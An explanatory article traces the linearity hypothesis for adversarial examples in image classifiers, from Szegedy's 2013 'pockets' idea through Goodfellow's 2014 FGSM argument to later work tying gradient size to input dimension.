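# The linearity hypothesis for adversarial examples and its critiques

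## Adversarial examples, gradients and piecewise linear networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker shifts the colour values of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now labels it as something else, such as an ostrich.

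Attacks of this general kind predate the term "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the emails. Lowd and Meek later did the same. Work on deep neural networks, beginning in 2013, added the surprising finding that the change could be almost invisible.

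Researchers still disagree about why such small changes to an input can change a network's output so much. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the linearity hypothesis. They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly despite their many layers, and that when an input has very many coordinates, tiny changes to all of them add up to a large change in the output. Others have since corrected, narrowed or rejected this argument.

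### Norms and perturbation budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A colour image from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072, and a 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, has 150,528. Here x is the list, d is its length, and every value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of length d, to x.

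A norm measures the size of δ. The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. An attack succeeds if it changes the predicted class without exceeding ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards everything below 1/255 of the range, and a classifier should not react to changes too small to be stored. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this choice reasonable but arbitrary. A change of ε to one corner pixel and a change of ε to every pixel have the same max norm, but they look different to a person. The Euclidean norm distinguishes them, since a perturbation that moves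 all d coordinates by ε has length ε√d. For an ImageNet image and a max-norm budget of 4/255, that length is about 6.1, so budgets in the two norms must be converted before they can be compared. Neither norm guarantees that the true class stays the same, so a budget is small enough only if people would still give the perturbed image its original label.

### The first-order approximation

The input gradient, g, lists the rate at which a model's output changes with each input coordinate. The output in question may be a class score or the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about the correct label. The first-order (or Taylor) approximation treats those rates as constant:

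output(x + δ) ≈ output(x) + g · δ

where g · δ means: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results.

Suppose a classifier assigns an input with three coordinates to class A if a linear score is negative and to class B if it is positive. The score has gradient g = (2, −3, 6) and equals −0.9 at the original input. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1 (a max-norm limit), the score rises most when each coordinate moves by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This raises the score by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, to 0.2, and flips the label to B. If the perturbation's Euclidean norm is instead limited to 0.1, the best perturbation is parallel to the gradient, roughly (0.029, −0.043, 0.086). It raises the score by only 0.7, so the input stays in class A. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.1 at random, with equal probability, the eight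 outcomes change the score by ±0.1, ±0.5, ±0.7 or ±1.1. The average change is zero, and only one of the eight outcomes flips the label.

The attacker's two gains are 0.1 × 11 and 0.1 × 7, where 11 is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates and 7 is the gradient's Euclidean length. In general, the largest change in output per unit of budget is the dual norm of the gradient. The sum of absolute values is dual to the max norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) apply the rule to the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. They say adversarial noise differs from random noise because the attacker fits δ to the gradient, so the coordinates' contributions add up, whereas random ones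 would mostly cancel. The dual norm also gives the smallest change that flips the label, which in the example is 0.9/11, about 0.082, in the max norm, or 0.9/7, about 0.129, in the Euclidean norm.

These sums are exact because the score in the example is linear. For a curved function, the first-order approximation becomes exact only as the perturbation shrinks to zero, and at any finite size the higher-order terms may outweigh the first-order term. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge this, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term dominates in practice. Local linearity is how closely a network follows its first-order approximation over the perturbation budget. First-order vulnerability is the part of the damage that the input gradient alone predicts, and much of the argument over the linearity hypothesis is about how large that part is.

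The standard attacks rely on the linear approximation to different degrees. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once, computing the gradient of the loss and moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in the max-norm example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats both as attempts to find the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. On a two-class linear classifier, a single FGSM step finds it. If PGD does much more damage than FGSM to some network, the gradient must have changed along the way.

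### Piecewise linear networks

Rectified linear unit (ReLU) networks, a widely used kind of neural network, are piecewise linear rather than linear. Each layer computes an affine function of its inputs (weighted sums plus constants), then applies the activation function max(0, a) to each result a. This function outputs a if a is positive and zero otherwise.

Two such units are enough to show the consequence. Let

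f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At the point (0.9, 0.4) both units are active, so f reduces to −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, and its gradient is (−1, 3) at that point and all nearby points. If x₂ increases past x₁, the second unit drops to zero and f becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1. The gradient then jumps to (1, 1), although f is continuous. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units.

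The same principle holds for deeper networks. Once the set of active units is fixed, each unit either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a single affine function. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is linear. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) describes the same idea geometrically, with finitely many polyhedra covering the input space and the function affine on each. A network with N hidden units can have up to 2^N such regions.

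Inside one linear region, the first-order approximation to a class score is exact, though the loss still bends a little because it is a curved function of the scores. This alone does not support the linearity hypothesis, because the definition of a piecewise linear network does not specify how large the regions are. A perturbation within the budget might stay inside one region or cross thousands, and the gradient might change a great deal or hardly at all from one region to the next. Only measurements on trained networks can determine how many regions a perturbation crosses and how much the gradient changes.

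### The 2013 discovery and the pockets explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while examining the common assumption that a network which has learned to classify an image will give the same answer for any image very close to it. Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean norm that makes the network output that label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is generally too hard to compute, so they used L-BFGS, a standard iterative optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and tuned the weight to get the smallest perturbation that worked.

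The search succeeded on every image tested, for small MNIST networks, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. One MNIST network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. But random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Other networks also misclassified some of the adversarial examples, including networks trained on a separate half of the data.

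It was unclear how a network could classify new images almost perfectly when practically every one of them had an error right beside it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image almost never hits. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, because there is a rational number between any two real numbers, yet a real number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. Tanay and Griffin later turned the analogy into a toy classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong, so it scores perfectly on a random test even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every test point.

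The analogy with the rational numbers cannot hold literally for a neural network. A network's scores are continuous, so if it misclassifies an input by some margin, it also misclassifies everything in a small ball around that input. The misclassified inputs therefore have positive volume, unlike the rationals. The analogy can still be read loosely, as a picture of small pockets of error scattered near almost every natural image, but that picture lacked a mechanism. Tanay and Griffin ask why training should produce such a strange decision rule, and they find only a suggestion in the 2013 paper that the high nonlinearity of deep networks makes it possible. Szegedy and colleagues offered the pockets only as a possible explanation.

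Some results in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" do not fit well with its explanation that adversarial examples lie in pockets. The paper also reports attacks on linear softmax classifiers trained on MNIST, which have no hidden units and have flat class boundaries, so pockets cannot form. The most lightly regularised of these classifiers failed under perturbations of 0.062, about the same size as those that fooled the deeper network. The paper also calculates an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a perturbation. The limit is 2.75 times for the first layer and 10 times for the second, and the product over all eight layers is roughly 790,000. A large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, as the paper notes, but linear maps can stretch perturbations without any pockets.

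Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linearity hypothesis a year later to counter this view, and two of the three had also co-written the 2013 paper. They argued that extreme nonlinearity was not needed to explain adversarial examples. The two accounts imply different surroundings for an ordinary image. If adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, an attacker has to search for them, whereas one step in roughly the right direction is enough to cross a flat boundary beyond which everything is misclassified.

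### Robust accuracy in 2026

Ordinary image classifiers are still about as easy to fool as they were in 2013, and specially trained ones are much harder to fool but still often fail. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they count the images on which a set of strong attacks fails. The published figures are therefore upper bounds, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes. The common choice is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. According to the same paper, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy at a max-norm budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against PGD in 2017 with adversarial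 training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard now has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% accuracy on clean images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the leader has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Both models are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The leaderboard, whose newest model dates from 2024, omits a higher ImageNet result from the same year. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy with a billion-parameter network and a training set of about a billion images. Robust models also don't necessarily see images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned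 categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched an individual's choice about half the time, which is chance, while the majority verdict of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

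## The 2014 argument that linearity is enough

The 2013 attacks had worked on linear softmax classifiers as well as deep networks, so Goodfellow and colleagues began with linear models and asked how much of the problem they could explain without nonlinearity. Many readers had taken the 2013 results as a flaw of deep networks in particular. The usual guesses at the cause were the networks' extreme nonlinearity and perhaps also too little regularisation or model averaging.

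### The dot-product argument

A linear model's score is w · x, where w is its list of weights. As in the earlier example with three coordinates, an attacker with a max-norm budget of ε does best with δ = ε · sign(w), and the score rises by

w · δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of weights (one per input coordinate) and m is their average absolute size. The budget ε limits each coordinate separately, so it stays the same however many coordinates there are. The gain grows in proportion to n.

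Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) explained the argument to a wider audience and includes a small numerical example. A two-class model has ten weights, each either 1 or −1, and gives an input a score of −3, which means a 5% probability of class 1. Karpathy moves every input value by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign. This adds 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 to the score, raising it to 2 and the probability of class 1 to 88%.

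A change of 0.5 is not small when the input values are between 1 and 5 in size, but real images have far more than ten coordinates. An MNIST digit has n = 784, and Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has n = 150,528, and with the ε = 0.007 they used for ImageNet, the gain is about 1,054m. The change to each value is about 36 times smaller for the photograph than for the digit, but the total gain is more than five times larger if m is the same.

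Suppose m = 0.01 in both cases, and the score starts at −3 again. The attack on the digit adds 1.96, which leaves the score at −1.04, so the label does not change. The attack on the photograph adds about 10.5, and the model now assigns the wrong class a probability of more than 99.9%.

Random noise changes the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by ε at random and all the weights have the same size, the typical change (one standard deviation) is εm√n, or 7m for the digit and about 2.7m for the photograph. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can therefore change the score 28 times as much as typical noise does on the digit, and 388 times as much on the photograph. This is why a model can classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still fail when the image is changed by a perturbation too small to see.

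Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a picture. A linear model responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up perfectly can outweigh a much stronger one that doesn't, even if a person sees only the stronger one.

Nothing guarantees that m stays the same as n grows. The formula also gives only the attacker's gain, and the ordinary score w · x may grow with n as well. The argument still shows that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues worded their conclusion for linear models.

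Karpathy also tried the attack on a real linear classifier, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Since the gradient of a linear score is just the weight vector, adding a small fraction of the "goldfish" weights to any image made the classifier label it a goldfish. The classifier was right on only about 3% of images, so this is weak evidence about models that work well. The comparison between levels of regularisation is more useful. A heavily regularised version, with smaller and smoother weights, needed noticeably larger changes before it failed, but its accuracy was only 1.6%. A lightly regularised version had 2.8% accuracy and gave wrong answers with 100% confidence on images that looked unchanged. This fits the formula, where smaller weights mean a smaller m and a smaller gain, and suggests that n alone does not determine how vulnerable a linear model is.

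### From linear models to networks

The argument so far covers models that are exactly linear. To extend it, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to how engineers build networks. Training works by passing gradients back through the layers, and a unit whose output has gone flat passes back almost nothing. Designers therefore prefer units that respond along straight lines:

- A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 whenever it is active.
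- A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest.
- An LSTM, a network for sequences such as text, carries its memory from one step to the next largely by addition.
- Sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve, but practitioners tune them to stay mostly in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

They hypothesized that networks built this way are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". If so, a perturbation computed by treating the network as linear should fool it.

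Karpathy argues this step slightly differently. He stresses that the components of a convolutional network are linear, because convolutions and matrix multiplications are weighted sums, and concludes that deep networks inherit the flaw. But he also says that the complete network is a highly nonlinear function of the image. Linear components aren't enough for the 2014 argument, which requires the whole network to respond nearly linearly over the distance the attacker moves.

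FGSM follows directly from assuming that it does. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by g · δ, where g is the input gradient of the loss. This is the same sum as before, with g in place of w, so the best perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

For logistic regression, the two-class linear model, this is exact. The loss depends only on the margin, which is the score with its sign set so that positive values favour the correct class, and it always falls as the margin rises. For a given class, the sign of the gradient is therefore the same everywhere, so the same perturbation works for every image, and one step reduces the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a deep network g varies from image to image, but Goodfellow and colleagues expected much of this regularity to remain, so that a perturbation made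 for one image would often work on others.

FGSM also takes little computation, because it needs only one backward pass instead of the repeated optimisation in the L-BFGS attack of 2013. Karpathy compares it to ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and backpropagation computes how each pixel, rather than each weight, affects the loss. FGSM is still a common baseline for fast attacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removed the backward pass by using a linear regression to predict the input gradient from the network's hidden states. This kept much of FGSM's success and raised the number of attacks per second by 532%.

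### How well one step worked

In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they applied an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On the scale that GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, 0.007 is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. Goodfellow later wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on common misconceptions, that the change exists only in the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and disappears in the published 8-bit picture.

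The error rates on whole test sets are better evidence than one panda:

| Model | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

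The logistic regression model is the clearest case because FGSM is exact for it and it misclassified only 1.6% of unmodified 3s and 7s. Its 99% error rate on perturbed digits means that almost every digit had a margin smaller than 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The perturbation is the pattern of the weights' signs, added for one digit and subtracted for the other. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

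The maxout result matters most for extending the argument to networks. Maxout networks of this kind misclassify about 1% of clean digits. A single FGSM step, calculated from the gradient at the original image, raised the error rate to 89.4%, and the network was more confident in its mistakes than softmax regression was. Another simple method, rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient, also produced adversarial examples reliably.

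How small these perturbations are depends on the dataset. The case for the max norm rested on changes too small for an 8-bit image to record, but the ε = 0.25 used on MNIST is about 64 times that size. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank paper, so a classifier ought to cope with changes of a quarter of the range, and people can still read the digits. The perturbation's Euclidean length is large, at 0.25 × √784 = 7. In lecture slides titled *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), Goodfellow shows a perturbation of length 3.96 that changes an image's true class, calls that length small, and adds that "we typically use 7". A random perturbation of length 3.96 does not change the true class. FGSM has to spread its change evenly over all the pixels, which keeps the digits legible, but the step is still long, so the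 MNIST rates don't show how linear a network is over a short one.

Goodfellow and colleagues also took one MNIST image, a 4, and added the FGSM direction to it in varying amounts, from large negative values of ε to large positive ones. They plotted the ten class scores of an ordinarily trained maxout network (before the softmax turns them into probabilities) against ε. The scores are visibly piecewise linear. The score for 4 is highest only in a narrow range around the original image. Outside that range, wrong classes have the highest score, each over a wide interval of ε, and the scores grow more and more extreme.

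In the plot, once the step is long enough, the label is wrong and stays wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets scattered like the rational numbers, because the label would then switch back and forth between right and wrong along the line. If the network is close to linear, a long enough step in any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient will raise the loss, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions.

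The plot is weaker as a measurement of linearity. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so straight segments are guaranteed and only the small number of visible bends is informative. The plot also covers a single image and extends far past any reasonable perturbation size, to inputs that no longer look like digits. Goodfellow later published a similar plot for a photograph of a car, and the caption says that the scores behave linearly "far from the data". A curve can look straight at that scale and still bend several times within the first 0.25, the range an attacker uses.

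Goodfellow and colleagues' second line of evidence was how models behave far from the training data. Linear models become more confident the further an input lies from the training images in some direction, so they should also give confident answers to meaningless inputs. The paper's appendix tests this with random Gaussian noise, counting any class probability above 50% as an error. The maxout network failed on 98.35% of the noise images, with 92.8% average confidence, and softmax regression failed on 59.8%. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network failed on 93.4%. To turn noise into a chosen class, such as "frog", they added a single gradient step and succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. These results fit a model that extrapolates in straight lines. But the noise images are very far from any photograph, and learning to reject them did not make a network resistant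 to adversarial changes. A maxout network trained on random noise learned to reject all of it but still failed when a gradient step was added to the noise.

### Tests of rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues then tested three other ideas on MNIST, each time with FGSM at ε = 0.25. For comparison, a single ordinary maxout network had an error rate of 89.4%.

One idea was that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate the classes, not what digits look like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, might treat an adversarial image as unnatural and lose confidence. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine. This generative model classifies images by itself, so the weakness could not lie in a separate classifier placed on top, and gradients can be computed through it. Its error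 rose from 0.88% on clean images to 97.5% under attack. The paper acknowledged that some other form of generative training might still help.

In his 2016 slides, Goodfellow gives a reason to doubt that generative training would help by default. Two models can assign almost the same probability to every image but classify every image differently. Training only to increase the probability of the images therefore doesn't strongly favor the model with sensible classes.

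Another possible explanation was that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out in an average. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by training twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and averaging their predictions. The ensemble's error was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks, so averaging gave no protection. The error was still 87.9% when the attack targeted only one, so the mistakes evidently aren't quirks of individual networks.

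Training on random noise barely helped against FGSM, which counts against the third candidate explanation, that networks fail because they have never seen slightly corrupted images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, and another with uniform noise between −ε and ε. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, close to an ordinary network's, and their confidence in the wrong answers was above 97%. The dot-product argument predicts this, since most noisy images barely change the loss and the network learns little from them. Training on FGSM examples did make a network more resistant to FGSM.

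Weight decay was a less successful control. It penalised the sum of the absolute weights during training, since the attacker's gain is proportional to that sum. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of the ε used for adversarial training, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training images. Smaller penalties allowed normal training but did not improve test-set error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do to a deep network, because no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every unit at once.

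These experiments count against the three remedies that people had in mind in 2014. They are less useful for deciding between linearity and explanations proposed later, because none of them varies a network's linearity while keeping everything else the same. A network could fail all three tests because it is nearly linear, or because its decision boundary lies close to the data for some other reason.

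### Four claims in one hypothesis

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", although they were about to argue against it. MIT lecture notes from 2018 are more cautious, and present it as "one hypothesis" about deep networks. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the 2014 paper as if it made a single claim. It makes at least four, and each could be true or false without settling the others:

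1. **Linearity is sufficient.** Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.
2. **Linearity is the main cause in deep networks.** Networks are vulnerable primarily because they behave almost linearly.
3. **Linearity explains transfer.** Adversarial examples fool several models because those models have all learned similar weights.
4. **Less linear models resist.** Switching to a more nonlinear kind of model can substantially reduce the vulnerability.

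The logistic regression result shows that linearity is sufficient in at least one case, since that model has no nonlinearity that could be responsible. It doesn't show that every high-dimensional linear classifier is easy to fool, and the εmn formula doesn't give the conditions under which one is. The formula also combines high dimension with linearity, which need not occur together. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) lists high dimension and local linearity as separate explanations that may both be true. In the high-dimensional explanation, almost every point lies close to a boundary. If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, a flat cut through the centre passes very near most of them once there are enough dimensions. Local linearity concerns how the model's output changes when the input moves, and a network could be locally linear with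 few inputs or many.

To explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and they found that softmax regression often repeats a maxout network's mistakes. Their case for nonlinear models rests mainly on radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond only near stored templates and were far less confident when fooled. They saw a conflict between robustness and ease of training, and wrote, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Unlike a purely linear model, a deep network could in principle escape this conflict, since with enough hidden units it can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around every training image. Two years later, however, Goodfellow listed "various non-linear units" among failed defences.

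The claim about the main cause is the most ambitious, and FGSM's success is the main evidence for it. This is good evidence against the pockets explanation, under which a single uncorrected step should nearly always miss, but weaker evidence for linearity over other alternatives. If a network is nearly linear over the budget and its gradient is large enough, FGSM will work. But FGSM can also work when the network is not nearly linear, because it only needs the sign of the gradient to point towards an input that the network gets wrong. For example, the loss might rise gently for the first tenth of the step and then climb steeply as the path enters regions with different gradients. If the label flips, the error rate counts this as a success for FGSM, even though the original gradient did not predict most of the increase in loss.

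Researchers still infer linearity from FGSM in this way. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied images altered so that networks trained on them learn nothing useful. They used the drop in accuracy under FGSM as a proxy for how linear those networks were. A bigger drop could mean that a network is more linear, but it could equally mean that it has larger gradients or smaller margins.

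Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear theory does not easily explain why multi-step attacks such as PGD beat FGSM, and they conclude that local nonlinearity is a critical factor. The objection refutes strict linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues never claimed for deep networks. Near-linear behaviour could still account for most of an attack's effect while the extra steps exploit the remaining nonlinearity. How much nonlinearity remains will differ between networks and perturbation budgets. It can be measured by comparing the actual rise in the loss with the predicted ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or by tracking how the gradient changes along the step. The 2014 paper reports neither measurement.

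## The argument that gradients grow with input dimension

The 2014 formula for an attacker's gain, εmn, can't be used to predict the effect of image size without knowing how the average weight m changes with the number of inputs n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues supply that relationship. Like Goodfellow and colleagues, they look for the cause of adversarial examples in the classifier rather than in the images. But they argue that damage grows with the square root of the input dimension d, because a layer with more inputs starts training with smaller weights. They extend the argument from one linear layer to deep networks and test how much of the damage to trained networks can be predicted from the gradient.

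### The first-order rule

Let L be the loss at an image and g its input gradient. In the earlier example with three coordinates, the best perturbation within a budget of ε changed a linear score by ε times the dual norm of its gradient. For the loss, the same holds to first order:

rise in loss ≈ ε × (dual norm of g)

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use "adversarial damage" for the average rise in loss, and "adversarial vulnerability" for the share of images whose predicted label can be changed by a permitted perturbation. The rule predicts damage, but only experiments can show whether it also predicts vulnerability, since the loss can rise a lot without the label changing.

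If the change per pixel is kept constant across image sizes, the max-norm budget stays at ε, while the Euclidean budget grows to ε√d, where d is the input dimension. If a typical gradient coordinate has size a, the max-norm attack raises the loss by about ε × da, and the Euclidean attack raises it by the same amount, about ε√d × a√d. So the choice of norm hardly matters, and the increase in loss stays constant as d grows only if a shrinks as fast as 1/d.

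### One neuron with many inputs

Standard initialisation draws a network's starting weights at random with mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Consider a single neuron with d inputs of typical size 1 and weights of variance 1/d. Its output is a sum of d random terms, each with variance 1/d, so its typical size is 1 whatever d is. Each weight has a typical size of 1/√d, which shrinks more slowly than 1/d as d grows.

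The weights themselves have a typical size of 1/√d. If they follow a normal distribution, their average absolute size is about 0.8/√d, and their absolute values add up to about 0.8√d. That sum is the attacker's gain per unit of max-norm budget:

| | d = 784 (MNIST) | d = 150,528 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 22 | 310 |
| Change from an attack with ε = 0.01 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
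| Typical change from random ±0.01 noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Budget needed to flip an output of size 1 | 0.045 | 0.0032 |

The ImageNet input has 192 times as many coordinates as the MNIST input, but the attacker's gain is only 14 times as large. It would be 192 times as large if the average weight stayed the same. Even so, an attack with ε = 0.01 can overwhelm the neuron's ordinary output.

Smaller starting weights would not solve the problem. Halving all of this neuron's weights halves both its output and the change an attacker can cause, so the same perturbation still flips the output's sign. In a deep network, smaller weights would also shrink the signal at each layer until training became impossible.

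### The theorems and what they leave out

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in a fully connected ReLU network at initialisation, the gradient of each class score has coordinates of typical size 1/√d, so first-order damage grows as √d. They prove the same for convolutional networks, including those with strided convolutions, which shrink the image by skipping positions. Neither result depends on the number or width of the layers.

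The hidden widths cancel out of the gradient's mean square at initialisation. Suppose a network has d inputs and two hidden layers, with h₁ and h₂ units. The gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all h₁h₂ paths from that pixel to the score, and each active path contributes the product of its three weights. Under He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, those weights have variances 2/d, 2/h₁ and 2/h₂. Each ReLU on the path is active half the time, which cancels the factors of 2 (the proof puts a ReLU after the output too), so the mean square of one path's contribution is 1/(dh₁h₂). Different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradient's mean square is the sum over all paths, h₁h₂/(dh₁h₂) = 1/d.

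The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- Weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. This is exactly true of fully connected networks and nearly true of convolutional ones, apart from the image borders.

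Training breaks the independence assumptions, so the theorems strictly describe only untrained networks. They also don't cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are common in modern image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) allow residual connections, but study only random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They show that, with high probability, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is at least about 1/√d times the size of the input, up to logarithmic factors. This bound limits how vulnerable such networks can be, and matches the √d law. It concerns labels rather than loss, and does not depend on the variance of the weights.

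Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception to the claim that architecture does not matter. Its weights are fixed at 1 divided by the number of inputs, much smaller than random weights would be, so the theory predicts smaller gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each of three ways of shrinking the image. The networks with average pooling were about as accurate as the others and more robust, but less robust than predicted. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training.

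*Robustness in deep learning* (2022) also finds that the effect of depth depends on initialisation. In networks whose weights barely move during training, extra depth improves average robustness exponentially under LeCun initialisation but reduces it polynomially under He initialisation. LeCun initialisation uses half the variance of He initialisation, so in a ReLU network the class scores shrink with depth along with the gradients, and the smaller gradients don't necessarily make the label harder to change.

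Some evidence suggests that the law still holds after training. De Palma and colleagues found that training left the distance to the nearest class boundary almost unchanged on MNIST and reduced it by roughly half an order of magnitude on CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still saw √d growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers of higher-resolution photographs failed under smaller perturbations, though they do not settle on a cause.

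In the enlarged-image experiment, after about 50 passes through the data, gradient norms on the training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size. On test images they kept rising and scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, gradients tend to return to their values at initialisation. This may explain why a theorem about random weights is useful for trained networks. Stopping training early slightly reduced accuracy but made the networks much less vulnerable.

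### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The first-order rule also explains what adversarial training does when the budget is small. Suppose a network trains on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for the same image after a one-step attack. To first order, the attacked image's loss is L + ε × (dual norm of g), so the average is

½L + ½(L + ε × dual norm of g) = L + (ε/2) × (dual norm of g)

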